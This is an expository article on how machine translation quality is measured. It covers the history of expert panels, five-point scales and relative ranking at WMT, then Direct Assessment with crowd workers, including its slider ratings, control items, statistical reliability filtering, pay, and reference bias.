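# Direct Assessment by crowd workers and BLEU as measures of machine translation quality

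## How people judged translations before Direct Assessment

Direct Assessment (DA) and BLEU both measure the quality of machine translation, in which a computer program translates text from one human language into another. In DA, people rate one translation at a time from 0 to 100, and the average rating becomes the translation program's score. Its designers intended it for anonymous workers hired online for small sums. BLEU is a program that counts the sequences of words a translation shares with a human translation of the same text. The same human translations can be reused for every new measurement, so BLEU costs almost nothing to run, and developers have long relied on it instead of asking people.

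Getting people to judge translation quality proved difficult. Between 1992 and 2014, evaluators moved from expert panels to five-point scales and then to rankings, and problems with these methods shaped Direct Assessment.

### Systems, segments and references

A *system* is whatever produces the translations being evaluated. It is usually a machine translation program, but sometimes a human translator is entered alongside the programs. All systems translate the same *test set*, a collection of texts that their builders did not use for training. Evaluators split the test set into *segments*, which are usually single sentences, though recently they have often been paragraphs. Each segment normally has a *reference*, a human translation of that segment.

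*Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2013) gives a short example. The German segment is "Vor den heiligen Stätten verbeugen", roughly "bow before the holy sites", and the reference translation is "Let's worship the holy places". Four systems produced "Bow down to the holy sites", "To the holy sites bow", "Before we bow to the Holy Places" and "Before the holy sites curtain". Most readers could rank these, but deciding how good each one is takes more thought, and the reference doesn't help much because it is a rather free translation.

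Much of the evidence about judging translations comes from WMT, which began in 2006 as a yearly workshop on machine translation and is now a conference. Each year its organisers release training data and a test set, research groups submit their systems' translations, and judges compare them. A separate task compares *metrics*, which are programs such as BLEU that score translations automatically. *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2014) reports that 23 institutions submitted 143 systems for ten translation directions that year. The test sets were news stories, about 3,000 sentences for most language pairs, with reference translations by professional translators. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced the 21st round, with up to 20 language pairs, and *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the human evaluation that followed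 covered 48 systems and 102,060 annotation items.

Human judgments have to be combined into one score per system. A developer who changes a system will improve some segments and worsen others, and wants to know whether the change helped overall. WMT's organisers want to rank a dozen or more systems per language pair. Metric developers need human scores too, because they usually test a metric by checking whether it ranks systems as human judges do, and that test means little if the human scores are mostly noise.

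In *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues contrast evaluating translation with evaluating text compression. Anyone who compresses the same file with the same method ten years from now will get the same file size. Translation quality can't be measured that directly, so the result depends on what evaluators ask the judges and how consistently the judges answer.

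### Adequacy and fluency

The two questions that evaluators settled on came out of a programme run by ARPA, the US defence research agency now called DARPA, which funded three machine translation systems in the early 1990s. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes how the first attempt at evaluation failed. In 1992, panels of professional translators graded the systems' output on a scale adapted from the one the US government used for human translators. The scale was appealing because nobody had designed it for machines, so it could not have been designed to favour one system. But few experts in each language pair could spare a week or more, and the panels struggled to reach a consensus. The systems also made so many unusual errors that the evaluators had to alter the grading limits, which reintroduced the bias they had hoped to avoid.

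They dropped the panels and split quality into two parts that ordinary readers could judge. *Adequacy* is how fully a translation expresses the meaning of the source or the reference. *Fluency* is how well formed and natural the translation is in its own language, regardless of meaning. To judge adequacy, readers needed to know only English. They were shown a professional translation in fragments, usually shorter than a sentence, and judged how much of each fragment's information was in the machine translation. To judge fluency, they saw only the machine translation and judged whether each sentence read like good English.

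In the German example, the more fluent translation is the less accurate one. "To the holy sites bow" is bad English but keeps the meaning. "Before we bow to the Holy Places" is decent English but turns an exhortation into a subordinate clause. All six WMT researchers who preferred one of these translations to the other in 2013 chose the first.

The new method relied on channelling the judgements of non-translators into many data points, as White and O'Connell put it in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*. In the January 1994 round, thirty evaluators made an average of 769 judgements each in a single day, including answers to comprehension questions. White and colleagues rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. French-to-English systems scored between 0.34 and 0.55 for fluency and between 0.55 and 0.79 for adequacy, so the measure did separate the systems. But an analysis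 of variance found that the scores also depended significantly on factors unrelated to system quality: who was judging, which text they had, its subject area, and where it came in their booklet.

### From five-point scales to relative ranking

WMT adopted five-point scales for adequacy and fluency in 2006. For adequacy, judges rated how much of the reference's meaning the translation expressed, from 5 ("All") through "Most", "Much" and "Little" down to 1 ("None"). The fluency scale ran from "Flawless English" to "Incomprehensible", with "Non-native English" in the middle.

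The following year, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) tested the scales themselves in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, using more than 100 judges and 330 hours of work. They reported that nobody had told the judges how many grammatical errors separate a 3 from a 4, so judges made up their own rules. Many judges seemed to use the numbers only to rank the translations on the screen. The two scores for a translation also tended to rise and fall together, so Callison-Burch and colleagues suspected that people cannot separate meaning from form.

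If judges were ranking anyway, why not ask them to rank? Callison-Burch and colleagues ran a second evaluation in which judges simply ordered five translations of one segment from best to worst, with ties allowed. To compare the methods they used Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures how often two judges give the same answer beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

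Here $P(A)$ is the share of cases in which the judges agree and $P(E)$ is the share in which they would agree by chance, so κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. When judges ranked sentences in 2007, two of them gave the same verdict on a pair of translations (first better, second better, or tied) 58.2% of the time. They would agree a third of the time by chance, so κ = (0.582 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.37.

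Judges agreed less on the five-point scales than when ranking, with a kappa of 0.25 for fluency and 0.23 for adequacy. The gap is partly due to kappa, which counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore recalculated agreement using only which of two translations each judge had scored higher. It rose to 0.28 and 0.31, still below ranking. Ranking was also faster, taking 20 seconds per sentence rather than 26. Agreement was higher still (0.54) when judges ranked only a highlighted phrase from each translation, but WMT soon dropped that variant.

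*Relative ranking* therefore replaced the five-point scales. A table from WMT (2016) shows the scales ending in 2007 and sentence ranking in use every year from then until 2016, when DA was added alongside it. Graham and colleagues point out in *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation* that the switch replaced two questions with one and, at the same time, replaced numerical scores with a ranking. Agreement went up, but the 2007 experiment could not show which change was responsible. One of them may even have lowered agreement while the other raised it by more.

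In the mature form of the method, a judge saw the source segment, the reference, and the translations of five randomly drawn systems, unnamed and in random order, and ranked the five translations. Each ranking gave ten pairwise comparisons, each recorded as a win for one system or as a tie. In 2013 a system's score was the share of non-tied comparisons that it won against each rival, averaged over the rivals. This score estimates the chance that a random judge, on a random segment, would prefer that system to a random opponent.

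### How far judges agreed

Agreement under relative ranking stayed low. Bojar and colleagues' 2014 findings give these averages over language pairs:

| Year | Pairwise comparisons collected | κ between judges | κ of judges with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 63,045 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 2012 | 101,969 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 2013 | 942,840 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 2014 | 328,830 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

The 2011 figures probably overstate agreement, because the judges that year also ranked reference translations among the machine output, and it is easy to agree that a professional translation is better than a machine's. Koehn (2007), in *Evaluating Evaluation*, had offered the rule of thumb that below 0.4, "we should start to worry". The last column is arguably more troubling. It shows how consistent judges were when given the same comparison twice, and they contradicted themselves quite often.

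Bojar and colleagues thought this did not undermine the published rankings, and called talk of a "crisis of confidence" overstated. Noisy judgements can still produce a sound average if there are enough of them. When the researchers computed the 2014 results by two different statistical methods, the order of the systems was identical for eight of the ten language pairs. This is some evidence that the rankings do not depend on the choice of method, but weaker evidence that the judgements were reliable, because both methods used the same judgements. Knowing which system is better overall also does little to predict how a given judge will compare two translations of a given sentence. When the researchers used the system rankings to predict individual judgements they had held back, the best method was right 48.2% of the time. Even always guessing the most frequent verdict for each pair of systems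 would have been right only 49.2% of the time.

### Crowd workers

WMT needed many judges to collect enough judgements, and most of them were researchers who had entered systems. This was slow and also risked bias. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues report in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?* that researchers slightly favoured the output of their own systems, even though they did not know which system had produced which translation.

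Crowdsourcing offered an alternative. The organiser of a big job splits it into small tasks and posts them on a website, where anyone who registers can do them for a small payment. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the site that WMT used, each task is called a *HIT* (human intelligence task). Crowd workers have no stake in which system wins, but they are anonymous and earn more per hour if they click without reading.

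WMT used both crowd workers and researchers as judges in 2012 and 2013. In 2013, each HIT (a unit of paid crowd work) contained three ranking tasks and paid $0.25, and 463 workers supplied about 664,000 of the comparisons. To catch careless workers, the organisers included pairs of translations on whose ranking the researchers had already agreed by a wide margin. They rejected the work of anyone who judged at least ten of these pairs and got more than half of them wrong.

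That threshold was low, and the agreement figures reflect it. Across the ten language pairs in the 2013 findings, κ averages roughly 0.40 among researchers and 0.25 among the crowd workers who passed. The gap varied a great deal. For Russian to English, both groups scored 0.32, while for English to Czech the researchers reached 0.41 and the crowd 0.08, barely above chance. Bojar and colleagues tried stricter thresholds on the Russian-to-English data. When workers had to pass 80% of the planted pairs instead of 50%, κ rose from 0.23 to 0.40, but only 1,851 of 16,605 rankings survived, and at 90%, κ fell again. They could not say whether the crowd was rushing or whether researchers share a way of looking at translations. The second possibility matters because judging workers by their agreement with experts would then exclude careful workers who have different priorities.

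In 2014 WMT went back to using researchers and "trusted friends of the community" as judges. One reason was the low agreement among crowd workers in some language pairs. The other was a new statistical method, borrowed from a system for matching players of online games, which let the organisers separate the translation systems with about a third as much data as the year before.

### What ranking left out

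Graham and colleagues interpreted the same figures differently. Researchers also agreed only weakly with one another and with their own earlier judgments, so replacing the crowd workers could not fully solve the problem. Graham and colleagues suspected that the question judges were asked was at fault, and they found two problems with it.

A ranking records which translation is better but not by how much, even though judges can see the difference. Placing "Bow down to the holy sites" above "Before the holy sites curtain" counts as one win, and so does placing a flawless translation above one whose only fault is a misplaced comma. Rankings therefore can't give a system an average quality score, only a record of wins against the other systems entered that year, which makes it hard to tell whether translation has improved since the last round. Ranking also requires many judgements. Simulations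 suggest that the number needed for reliable distinctions grows with the square of the number of systems, and that WMT may have needed up to three times what it collected in 2012. The English-to-German task of 2014 had 18 systems, or 153 pairs to distinguish. Nine of the systems ended up in a single tie, and the organisers, who blamed a shortage of data, lowered their confidence level from 95% to 90% for that task alone.

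The other fault is that neighbouring translations sway the judge. A mediocre translation gets a lower mark beside an excellent one than it would alone. Relative ranking cannot avoid this, because the judge's task is to compare the translations. White and colleagues worried about a similar effect in 1994, and shuffled their booklets so that a hard passage would not always affect the marks of the one after it. Going back to numerical scores does not remove the problem by itself, since WMT's judges in 2007 had also scored translations with up to four others in view.

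## What a crowd worker is asked to do

In DA, a worker sees one translation at a time, no longer alongside others, and moves a slider to show how good it is. Graham and colleagues published the full procedure in September 2015, after earlier trials on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

### One adequacy rating

Before accepting a HIT, the worker learns that it contains 100 translations, which then appear one per screen. Each screen has grey text at the top and black text below it. The worker rates how far they agree with the statement "The black text adequately expresses the meaning of the gray text." They answer on a slider that starts in the middle and runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The slider has marks at the quarter, halfway and three-quarter points but no numbers, although the software records its position as a rating out of 100. The worker cannot change a rating after submitting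 it.

The grey text is the reference and the black text is the translation under evaluation. The instructions don't mention that a machine produced the translation, in case knowing this biases the rating. For the German example quoted earlier, the worker would see "Let's worship the holy places" in grey and, say, "Bow down to the holy sites" in black, but not the German sentence.

Graham and colleagues leave out the source text because they assume that the reference expresses its meaning accurately. If it does, a translation that means the same as the reference also means the same as the source, so the worker needs to know only the target language. White and colleagues took the same approach in 1994.

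Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) argue in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* that if workers who can read the source were shown it alongside the reference, some would consult it and others would not, because crowd workers tend to skip anything they can do without. Showing the source instead of the reference would make each rating slower and harder, and would shrink the pool of qualified workers. It would also add a cause of disagreement, since raters vary in how well they know the source language.

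### Why a slider, and why one translation at a time

*Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013) makes the case for the slider. A five-point scale can force a rater to choose repeatedly between two categories when neither fits. Psychologists had avoided this problem since the 1920s by asking people to mark an X on a line, usually 100 mm long, and the slider is the digital version of that line.

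The slider has labels only at its ends because descriptions along a scale can distort the answers. In medical research, patients' ratings of their own health depended heavily on how the descriptions were worded. Labels meant as opposites may not be opposites, and a label meant as neutral may carry its own meaning. Asking workers how much they agree with a single statement avoids such labels, though some later methods of rating translations brought written descriptions back.

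Graham and colleagues compared the slider with a five-point scale for rating fluency and found that the slider alone did little for consistency. To calculate κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, they divided the slider ratings into bands. With five bands, κ was slightly lower than on the five-point scale, by 0.009 for workers repeating their own ratings and by 0.041 between workers. With four bands, which match the marks on the slider, κ was slightly higher, by 0.023 and 0.014 respectively. Consistency rose much more once they removed unreliable workers, whom they identified by applying a statistical test to the slider ratings. The same test did not work on five-point ratings.

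Showing one translation per screen stops neighbouring translations from swaying the rating. Workers can't go back to earlier screens, which prevents them from revising a rating after seeing a later translation. Some of the control items hidden in each HIT are repeats, and a worker who could go back could copy the earlier rating.

The worker sees all the text as images, because someone could write a program to copy ordinary text from the page, calculate a score and collect the payment. Graham's *crowd-alone*, the software released for running these evaluations, makes the images automatically in about four minutes per 1,000 sentences.

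### The fluency task

Workers rate fluency in separate HITs with the same slider. The screen shows only the translation, and the statement is "The text is fluent English" (or the equivalent in another target language). Because workers don't see the reference, they cannot favour translations that resemble it.

Separating the tasks also reopened the question, raised at WMT in 2007, of whether people can tell adequacy from fluency at all. Graham and colleagues point out that the judges that year gave both scores at the same time, which could have inflated the correlation between the scores. They also argue that a correlation does not by itself show that people can't tell the two apart, because psychologists expect measurements of related things to correlate and count it in the measurements' favour when they do. An adequacy score also does not make a fluency score redundant, because a translation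 that conveys only half the meaning may or may not be good English.

Fluency alone is not enough to rank systems, since a system could produce perfect English unrelated to the source. Graham and colleagues therefore rank systems by adequacy and use fluency only to break ties. In their Spanish-to-English evaluation, they ranked one system below another because it scored significantly lower for adequacy, even though it scored higher for fluency.

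Graham, Baldwin and colleagues had also tried other ways of asking about fluency. *Crowd-Sourcing of Human Judgments of Machine Translation Fluency* describes eight versions of the task, which they gave to 536 workers. One asked how fluent the writer was, because people usually call a person fluent rather than a text. Another asked whether the text was "clearly written". Others removed the marks from the slider, added a number that changed as it moved, or showed a reference translation. The paper draws on about 91,000 ratings but doesn't compare how consistent they were under each version, so it gives little reason to prefer the standard wording to the alternatives.

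### Time, pay and cost

Graham and colleagues timed the workers who passed their reliability checks. For translations from Spanish into English, an adequacy rating took 25.5 seconds on average and a fluency rating 12.3 seconds. For English into Spanish, the averages were 29.0 and 12.0 seconds. They give 50.9 seconds per translation for relative ranking at WMT in 2012, which would mean that an adequacy rating takes half as long. The saving is uncertain because Callison-Burch and colleagues had timed ranking at 20 seconds per sentence in 2007, which would make it slightly faster than an adequacy rating.

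*Direct Assessment* (Graham, 2016), a set of slides on WMT's first trial of the method, estimates that ranking systems takes 2.5 hours of rating per system with DA and about 8 hours with relative ranking. The DA estimate assumes that 500 ratings per system are enough, though Graham notes that some evaluations might need more.

A HIT of 100 adequacy ratings paid US$0.90 and a HIT of 100 fluency ratings paid US$0.50. Adequacy paid more because the worker had to read two texts. At 25.5 seconds per rating, an adequacy HIT takes 42.5 minutes, so the hourly wage in US dollars is

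$$\frac{0.90 \times 3600}{100 \times 25.5} \approx 1.27$$

The same calculation gives about US$1.46 an hour for fluency. Graham and colleagues reported that workers in their earlier fluency trials, which paid the same rate, earned an average of US$1.86 an hour. Those who passed the reliability check averaged only US$1.61, because payment per HIT rewards speed and careful workers take longer.

Graham and colleagues say they kept pay low to protect the quality of the data. In a pilot, paying US$1 or more per HIT attracted many more workers whose ratings were useless. They still paid most of these workers, because they refused payment only when someone was plainly clicking at random or using a program. They published no figures from the pilot, so it is hard to know how strong the effect was. They cite Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011), who blame the lack of a good reputation system, since requesters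 can't direct higher pay to good workers if they can't identify them. Graham and colleagues suggest that their own reliability checks, collected over time, could supply that information.

The ethical objection is that such wages are far below the legal minimum in most developed countries. Graham and colleagues accept that some workers may be students or volunteers, but think that others almost certainly depend on the income. Workers also risk having a requester reject a HIT they completed honestly. However, people take the work voluntarily and know the terms, and requesters might withdraw many tasks if they had to pay a minimum wage. The university's ethics advisers compared the ratings to a taste test and did not require a full review, because the researchers were not collecting information about the workers themselves. This reasoning does not address whether the pay is fair, which Graham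 and colleagues describe as unresolved.

These wages made DA cheap. Graham and colleagues put the cost at about US$40 per system for one language direction and one of the two questions, but their own counts suggest it was lower. In the Spanish-to-English evaluation, the HITs they paid for come to about US$31 per system for adequacy and US$11 for fluency, before Amazon's fee. Both figures include payments for ratings they later discarded.

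### Languages the crowd could not cover

Workers do not see the source text, so someone who knows no Czech can rate translations from Czech into English. Rating translations into Czech requires Czech speakers, and Mechanical Turk had too few of them.

Graham and colleagues first tried to recruit native speakers by accepting only workers with Amazon's "master" status who were registered in a country where people speak the target language. Hardly anyone responded. They replaced the master requirement with a 95% approval rate on a worker's previous HITs. English HITs then filled quickly, but the others did not. They removed the location limit for every language except English, partly because native speakers living abroad had asked to take part. French, Spanish and German HITs then attracted enough workers, but Czech ones still did not, so Graham and colleagues dropped English-to-Czech from the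 study. They blamed the combination of the language and the pay, but did not report offering Czech speakers more.

Workers who responded did not always give usable ratings either. Fewer than a third of the completed German HITs came from workers who passed the reliability check.

The same imbalance appeared at WMT in 2016. Graham reported no trouble finding workers for any language pair with English as the target. For translation from English, only Russian had enough workers, and the researchers who had entered systems had to judge the other languages. WMT therefore still relied on researchers when it used DA. *Findings of the 2018 conference on machine translation WMT18* (2018) describes an official evaluation in which both researchers and Mechanical Turk workers rated adequacy on a 100-point scale.

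### Rating against the source

The form of DA described so far, in which the rater compares the translation with a reference, is called *reference-based*. Bilingual raters can instead compare the translation with the original text, which is called *source-based* DA. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), one of the studies that compared machines with human translators, used the source-based form to avoid reference bias. The bilingual raters hired for the study saw the Chinese text and an English translation, and judged how accurately the English expressed the meaning of the Chinese, using a slider from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("Perfectly").

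The choice also affects whether a human translation can be scored alongside the systems' output. Organisers can have raters score the reference in source-based DA, but not in reference-based DA, because raters would be comparing the reference with itself. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) reports that WMT 2019 used source-based ratings for translations from English into German and Russian, and reference-based ratings for translations from German into English. The organisers therefore needed a second human translation to compare with the German-to-English systems.

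Some evidence suggests that the two directions of comparison lead to similar results. In *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019), professional translators assessed a set of English-to-German systems once from the source side and once from the target side. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 0.98, so the results for these systems could still differ substantially between the two directions.

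### Do raters favour translations that resemble the reference?

A worker who sees the reference "Let's worship the holy places" but not the German source may mark down "Bow down to the holy sites" for differing from the reference, even though it is closer to the German. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, argue that raters systematically penalize such differences.

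Twenty native English speakers, all translators or researchers with relevant degrees, rated 100 machine translations from Chinese on a five-point scale for how much of the reference's meaning each expressed. Each translation had four references by professional translators, and the raters worked in four groups of five, each with a different set of references. The sentences were chosen because an automatic metric gave them very different scores depending on the reference, which should make bias easy to see. Five more raters, who knew Chinese, compared the same translations with the source.

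Fomicheva and Specia found that ratings depended on which reference the raters saw. Agreement between raters with different references had an average κ of 0.163, compared with 0.197 between raters who shared a reference, and they reported the difference as statistically significant. It was 0.190 between raters who used the source. The average rating also varied with the reference, from 1.98 in one group to 2.74 in another. For example, the machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" averaged 3.4 in the group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control", and 2.0 in the group whose reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself." Fomicheva and Specia concluded that raters should normally work from the source.

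Ma and colleagues reanalysed the data and found mistakes in the statistics. Fomicheva and Specia had estimated the uncertainty in each average κ by repeatedly drawing 20 pairs of raters and recalculating it. A standard bootstrap draws as many pairs as the data contain and can draw the same pair more than once, but they drew fewer pairs and allowed no repeats. They also repeated the draw too few times and reported too narrow a range of the results. After Ma and colleagues corrected these mistakes, the confidence intervals for shared and different references overlapped. When they compared the κ of individual pairs of raters, a pair who shared a reference differed significantly from a pair who did not in 13% of cases, but two pairs who each shared a reference differed almost as often, in 12%.

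Their answer on the average ratings is weaker. They point out that individual raters with the same reference differed by as much as 0.97, more than the 0.76 between the highest and lowest groups. But each group's figure is an average over five raters, and averages should differ much less than individuals do. The references may well have shifted the ratings. All the systems are judged against the same reference, and a shift that is equal for every system would not change their ranking. The ranking would be biased if some systems' translations resembled the reference more than others did.

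Ma and colleagues then ran an experiment with DA itself, using the same 100 Chinese-to-English translations and another 70 from English into Spanish. Professional translators corrected each machine translation after seeing the source but not the reference. These corrections, called *post-edits*, should differ from the machine translation only where the machine made a mistake. Crowd workers then rated each translation in two runs, once against the ordinary reference and once against the post-edit, with at least 15 ratings per translation in each run. If raters mark down wording that differs from the reference they are shown, a good translation that differs from the ordinary reference should score low against it and high against the post-edit.

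This hardly ever happened. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for Chinese to English and 0.854 for English to Spanish. BLEU, which directly rewards shared wording, correlated with the post-edit ratings at only 0.399 and 0.588. One translation in each language pair stood out. In the Chinese case, the reference contained a mistake. In the Spanish case, the source was "A straightforward man", the machine output was "Un hombre sencillo" (a simple man) and the reference was "Un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Both translations are acceptable but differ in meaning, so workers who saw the reference gave the machine output a lower score. Ma and colleagues judged that one such case per language pair was too little to show a general bias.

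This is better evidence about DA than the 2016 study, which used a different scale and averaged far fewer ratings per translation. It makes a strong bias unlikely, but it did not compare systems, so those whose output resembles the reference may still have a small advantage. *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023) still listed the choice between source and reference as unresolved.

Even an unbiased rater can only be as accurate as the reference. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." The sentence is ambiguous about whose proposal it was, but a translator may have to choose. If the reference uses one reading, a rater who sees only the reference will treat the other as an error. The paper is mainly about automatic metrics, but its argument applies equally to human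 raters.

References also contain plain mistakes. Ma and colleagues expected these to be rare, though they had not counted them. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT evaluations from 2022 to 2024 in which expert annotators had marked every error in the references as well as in the machine translations. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of reference segments had at least one error, counting minor ones. The reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024. When a system translates better than the reference, a reference-based rater who notices the difference cannot tell which is wrong, and under the instructions should lower the system's score.

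## How unreliable workers are detected

The requester sees only a worker's ratings, which don't directly show whether the worker read all 100 translations in a HIT or dragged the slider at random. Graham and colleagues therefore hid control items among the translations to test each worker. Only about a third of the workers who rated adequacy in their main study passed, so the results depend heavily on whether the test removes the right people.

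### Consistency instead of agreement with experts

In 2013 WMT checked its crowd workers against experts, a method Graham and colleagues argued against. Experts also disagree with each other, so even a perfectly reliable worker will sometimes disagree with them. Filtering by agreement keeps the workers whose rating habits match the experts', which automatically raises agreement, and the higher figure can then be mistaken for evidence of quality. A worker who always rates ten points higher than the experts might fail the check, although subtracting ten would correct the scores. For some purposes, ordinary readers' opinions may even be a better standard than experts'.

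Direct Assessment defines a reliable worker as one whose ratings are consistent with each other. Such a worker gives similar ratings to the same translation when shown it twice, and a lower rating when words are missing from it. A worker can be harsh or lenient overall and still count as reliable.

Graham and colleagues also decided against an entrance test. Workers are anonymous, so they could get someone else to take it, and skilled workers could pass it honestly and then rush through the paid work. Control items appear in every HIT instead, so workers are checked throughout.

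### The control items

Of the 100 items in a HIT, 70 are genuine system outputs and 30 are control items, each paired with one of the outputs:

| Part of the HIT | System outputs | Control items |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that appear alongside a damaged copy | 10 | 10 damaged copies |
| Outputs that appear a second time, unchanged | 10 | 10 repeats |
| Outputs whose reference also appears as an item to rate | 10 | 10 references |
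| Outputs with no control item | 40 | none |

At least 40 other items separate the two members of a pair, so a worker is unlikely to remember the earlier rating.

To damage a translation for the adequacy task, the software deletes a run of words at a random position, as if the system had left out a phrase. Early trials showed that longer translations had to lose more words for workers to notice:

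| Length of translation (words) | Words deleted |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | 1 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–8 | 3 |
| 9–15 | 4 |
| 16–20 | 5 |
| More than 20 | one fifth of the length, rounded down |

For example, the software deletes five words from this invented 18-word translation: "The minister said on Tuesday that the bridge would stay closed until engineers had checked all its cables." If it happens to delete "would stay closed until engineers", the damaged copy reads "The minister said on Tuesday that the bridge had checked all its cables." This is grammatical English, so a worker who doesn't compare it with the reference could easily miss the damage. Most deletions are easier to notice.

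For the fluency task, the software picks two words at random and inserts a copy of each elsewhere in the sentence, but never next to the original or at either end. The result might be "The minister closed said on Tuesday that the bridge would stay closed until engineers Tuesday had checked all its cables." Two extra words were enough to make a sentence of any length less fluent.

When a reference comes up as an item in the adequacy task, the grey text and the black text are identical. Graham and colleagues admit that this check seems too obvious to be useful, but many workers failed it by giving low adequacy ratings to an exact copy of the text above it.

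### The reliability test

Graham and colleagues assume that a consistent worker will rate a set of translations significantly higher than a set known to be worse. They also assume that if a consistent worker rates the same translations twice, the two sets of ratings will not differ significantly.

Graham and colleagues use the damaged copies and the repeats to check these assumptions for each worker. A reliable worker's ratings should contradict the null hypothesis that a translation and its repeat differ in rating at least as much as a translation and its damaged copy. They test this hypothesis with the *Wilcoxon rank-sum test*, which uses only the order of the differences and so doesn't require them to follow a bell curve. The test produces a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this strong if the damage did not affect the worker's ratings. They keep a worker's ratings if p is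 below 0.05 and otherwise discard all of that worker's HITs.

Suppose that two invented workers have completed one HIT each. For every pair, subtract the damaged copy's rating from the original's, or the second rating of a repeated translation from the first:

| Worker | Original minus damaged copy | First rating minus second |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 35, 22, 41, 18, 30, 9, 27, 50, 15, 33 | 4, −11, 2, −7, 16, −5, 8, 1, −12, 6 |
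| Random clicker | 48, −31, 12, −66, 25, −8, 70, −19, −42, 37 | −27, 55, 9, −50, 33, −14, 61, −3, 20, −72 |

The next step is to rank each worker's 20 differences together, from 1 (lowest) to 20 (highest), and add up the ranks of the ten that come from damaged copies. If the damage had no effect on the ratings, this sum would average 105. The highest possible sum is 155.

For the careful worker the sum is 153. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten ranks out of 20, and only four of them add up to 153 or more, so

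$$p = \frac{4}{184{,}756} \approx 0.00002$$

and the worker passes easily. The random clicker's sum is 106, which gives a p-value of almost 0.5, so the random clicker fails. With ten pairs of each kind, a worker needs a sum of at least 128 to pass. About one random clicker in twenty will reach it by luck, since that is what a threshold of 0.05 allows.

Workers who pass then face a separate check on the repeats alone, which compares all their first ratings with all their second ratings. In the main study, it excluded no adequacy workers and only two fluency workers. This is not surprising, because the check detects only a general drift upwards or downwards. A worker whose second ratings are far above the first half the time and far below them the other half would pass.

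### Comparing tests

The choice of statistical test greatly affects how many workers are kept. In 2013, Graham and colleagues tried Welch's t-test and the Mann–Whitney U test on fluency ratings of 560 translations. Welch's t-test compares averages and allows the two groups to vary by different amounts. The Mann–Whitney U test, also called the rank-sum test, is the one they later adopted.

| Filter | Workers kept | Ratings kept | Average gap when one worker rates a translation twice | Average gap between two workers |
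|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 14.0 | 28.9 |
| Welch's t-test | 13.1% | 23.5% | 9.5 | 25.2 |
| Mann–Whitney | 35.7% | 48.8% | 13.1 | 25.0 |

Workers who passed the t-test repeated their own ratings more closely than workers who passed the Mann–Whitney test, but they agreed with each other no better. The Mann–Whitney test kept twice as many ratings. Since a system's score averages ratings from many workers, the extra ratings are probably worth more than the extra self-consistency.

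The improvement in self-consistency is also partly built in, because workers whose repeated ratings are close together are more likely to pass the filter. Graham and colleagues had made the same objection to filtering by agreement with experts. Agreement between different workers is a more independent check, and filtering improved it less. With ratings sorted into five bands, filtering with the t-test raised κ from 0.496 to 0.647 for workers repeating their own ratings, but only from 0.119 to 0.128 between workers. Part of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in how leniently workers rate, which the filter is not meant to remove.

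Filtering also changed the ranking of systems less than one might expect, because random clickers can't favour any system consistently and their errors tend to cancel out. But their ratings pull all the systems' scores towards the same average. In a small trial with 11 systems, the gap between the best and worst fluency scores grew from 25 points to 33 after the t-test removed unreliable workers. A few systems also changed places, and Graham and colleagues considered even two systems in the wrong order a concern.

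### How many workers pass

The main study re-ran WMT's 2012 evaluation of Spanish-to-English and English-to-Spanish systems with crowd workers. Graham and colleagues reported these results, counting as passed only workers who met both assumptions:

| Task | Workers | Workers who passed | HITs completed | HITs paid for | HITs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English, adequacy | 319 | 94 | 543 | 410 | 192 |
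| Spanish to English, fluency | 102 | 53 | 288 | 260 | 152 |
| English to Spanish, adequacy | 45 | 21 | 278 | 245 | 204 |
| English to Spanish, fluency | 37 | 21 | 336 | 250 | 211 |

English speakers did worse than Spanish speakers, as they had in 2013. That year, 62.5% of the Spanish ratings passed the stricter t-test, compared with 57.9% of the French, 10% of the English and none of the German. Graham and colleagues could not explain why English speakers did worse, and thought it might be chance.

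Some of the difference in the main study may come from the test itself. The English-to-Spanish adequacy workers averaged about six HITs each, and the Spanish-to-English workers averaged fewer than two. Each extra HIT adds ten damaged pairs and ten repeats, which makes it easier for a moderately careful worker to reach significance. Within the English-to-Spanish group, workers who passed averaged nearly ten HITs, and workers who failed averaged about three. But careful workers may also stay longer, and the published totals are not enough to separate the two explanations.

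The table also shows that Graham and colleagues paid for many HITs that they then discarded, including 218 of the 410 in the Spanish-to-English adequacy task. They paid for these HITs because failing the test is weak evidence of cheating. The threshold is high, and someone working in good faith can miss it.

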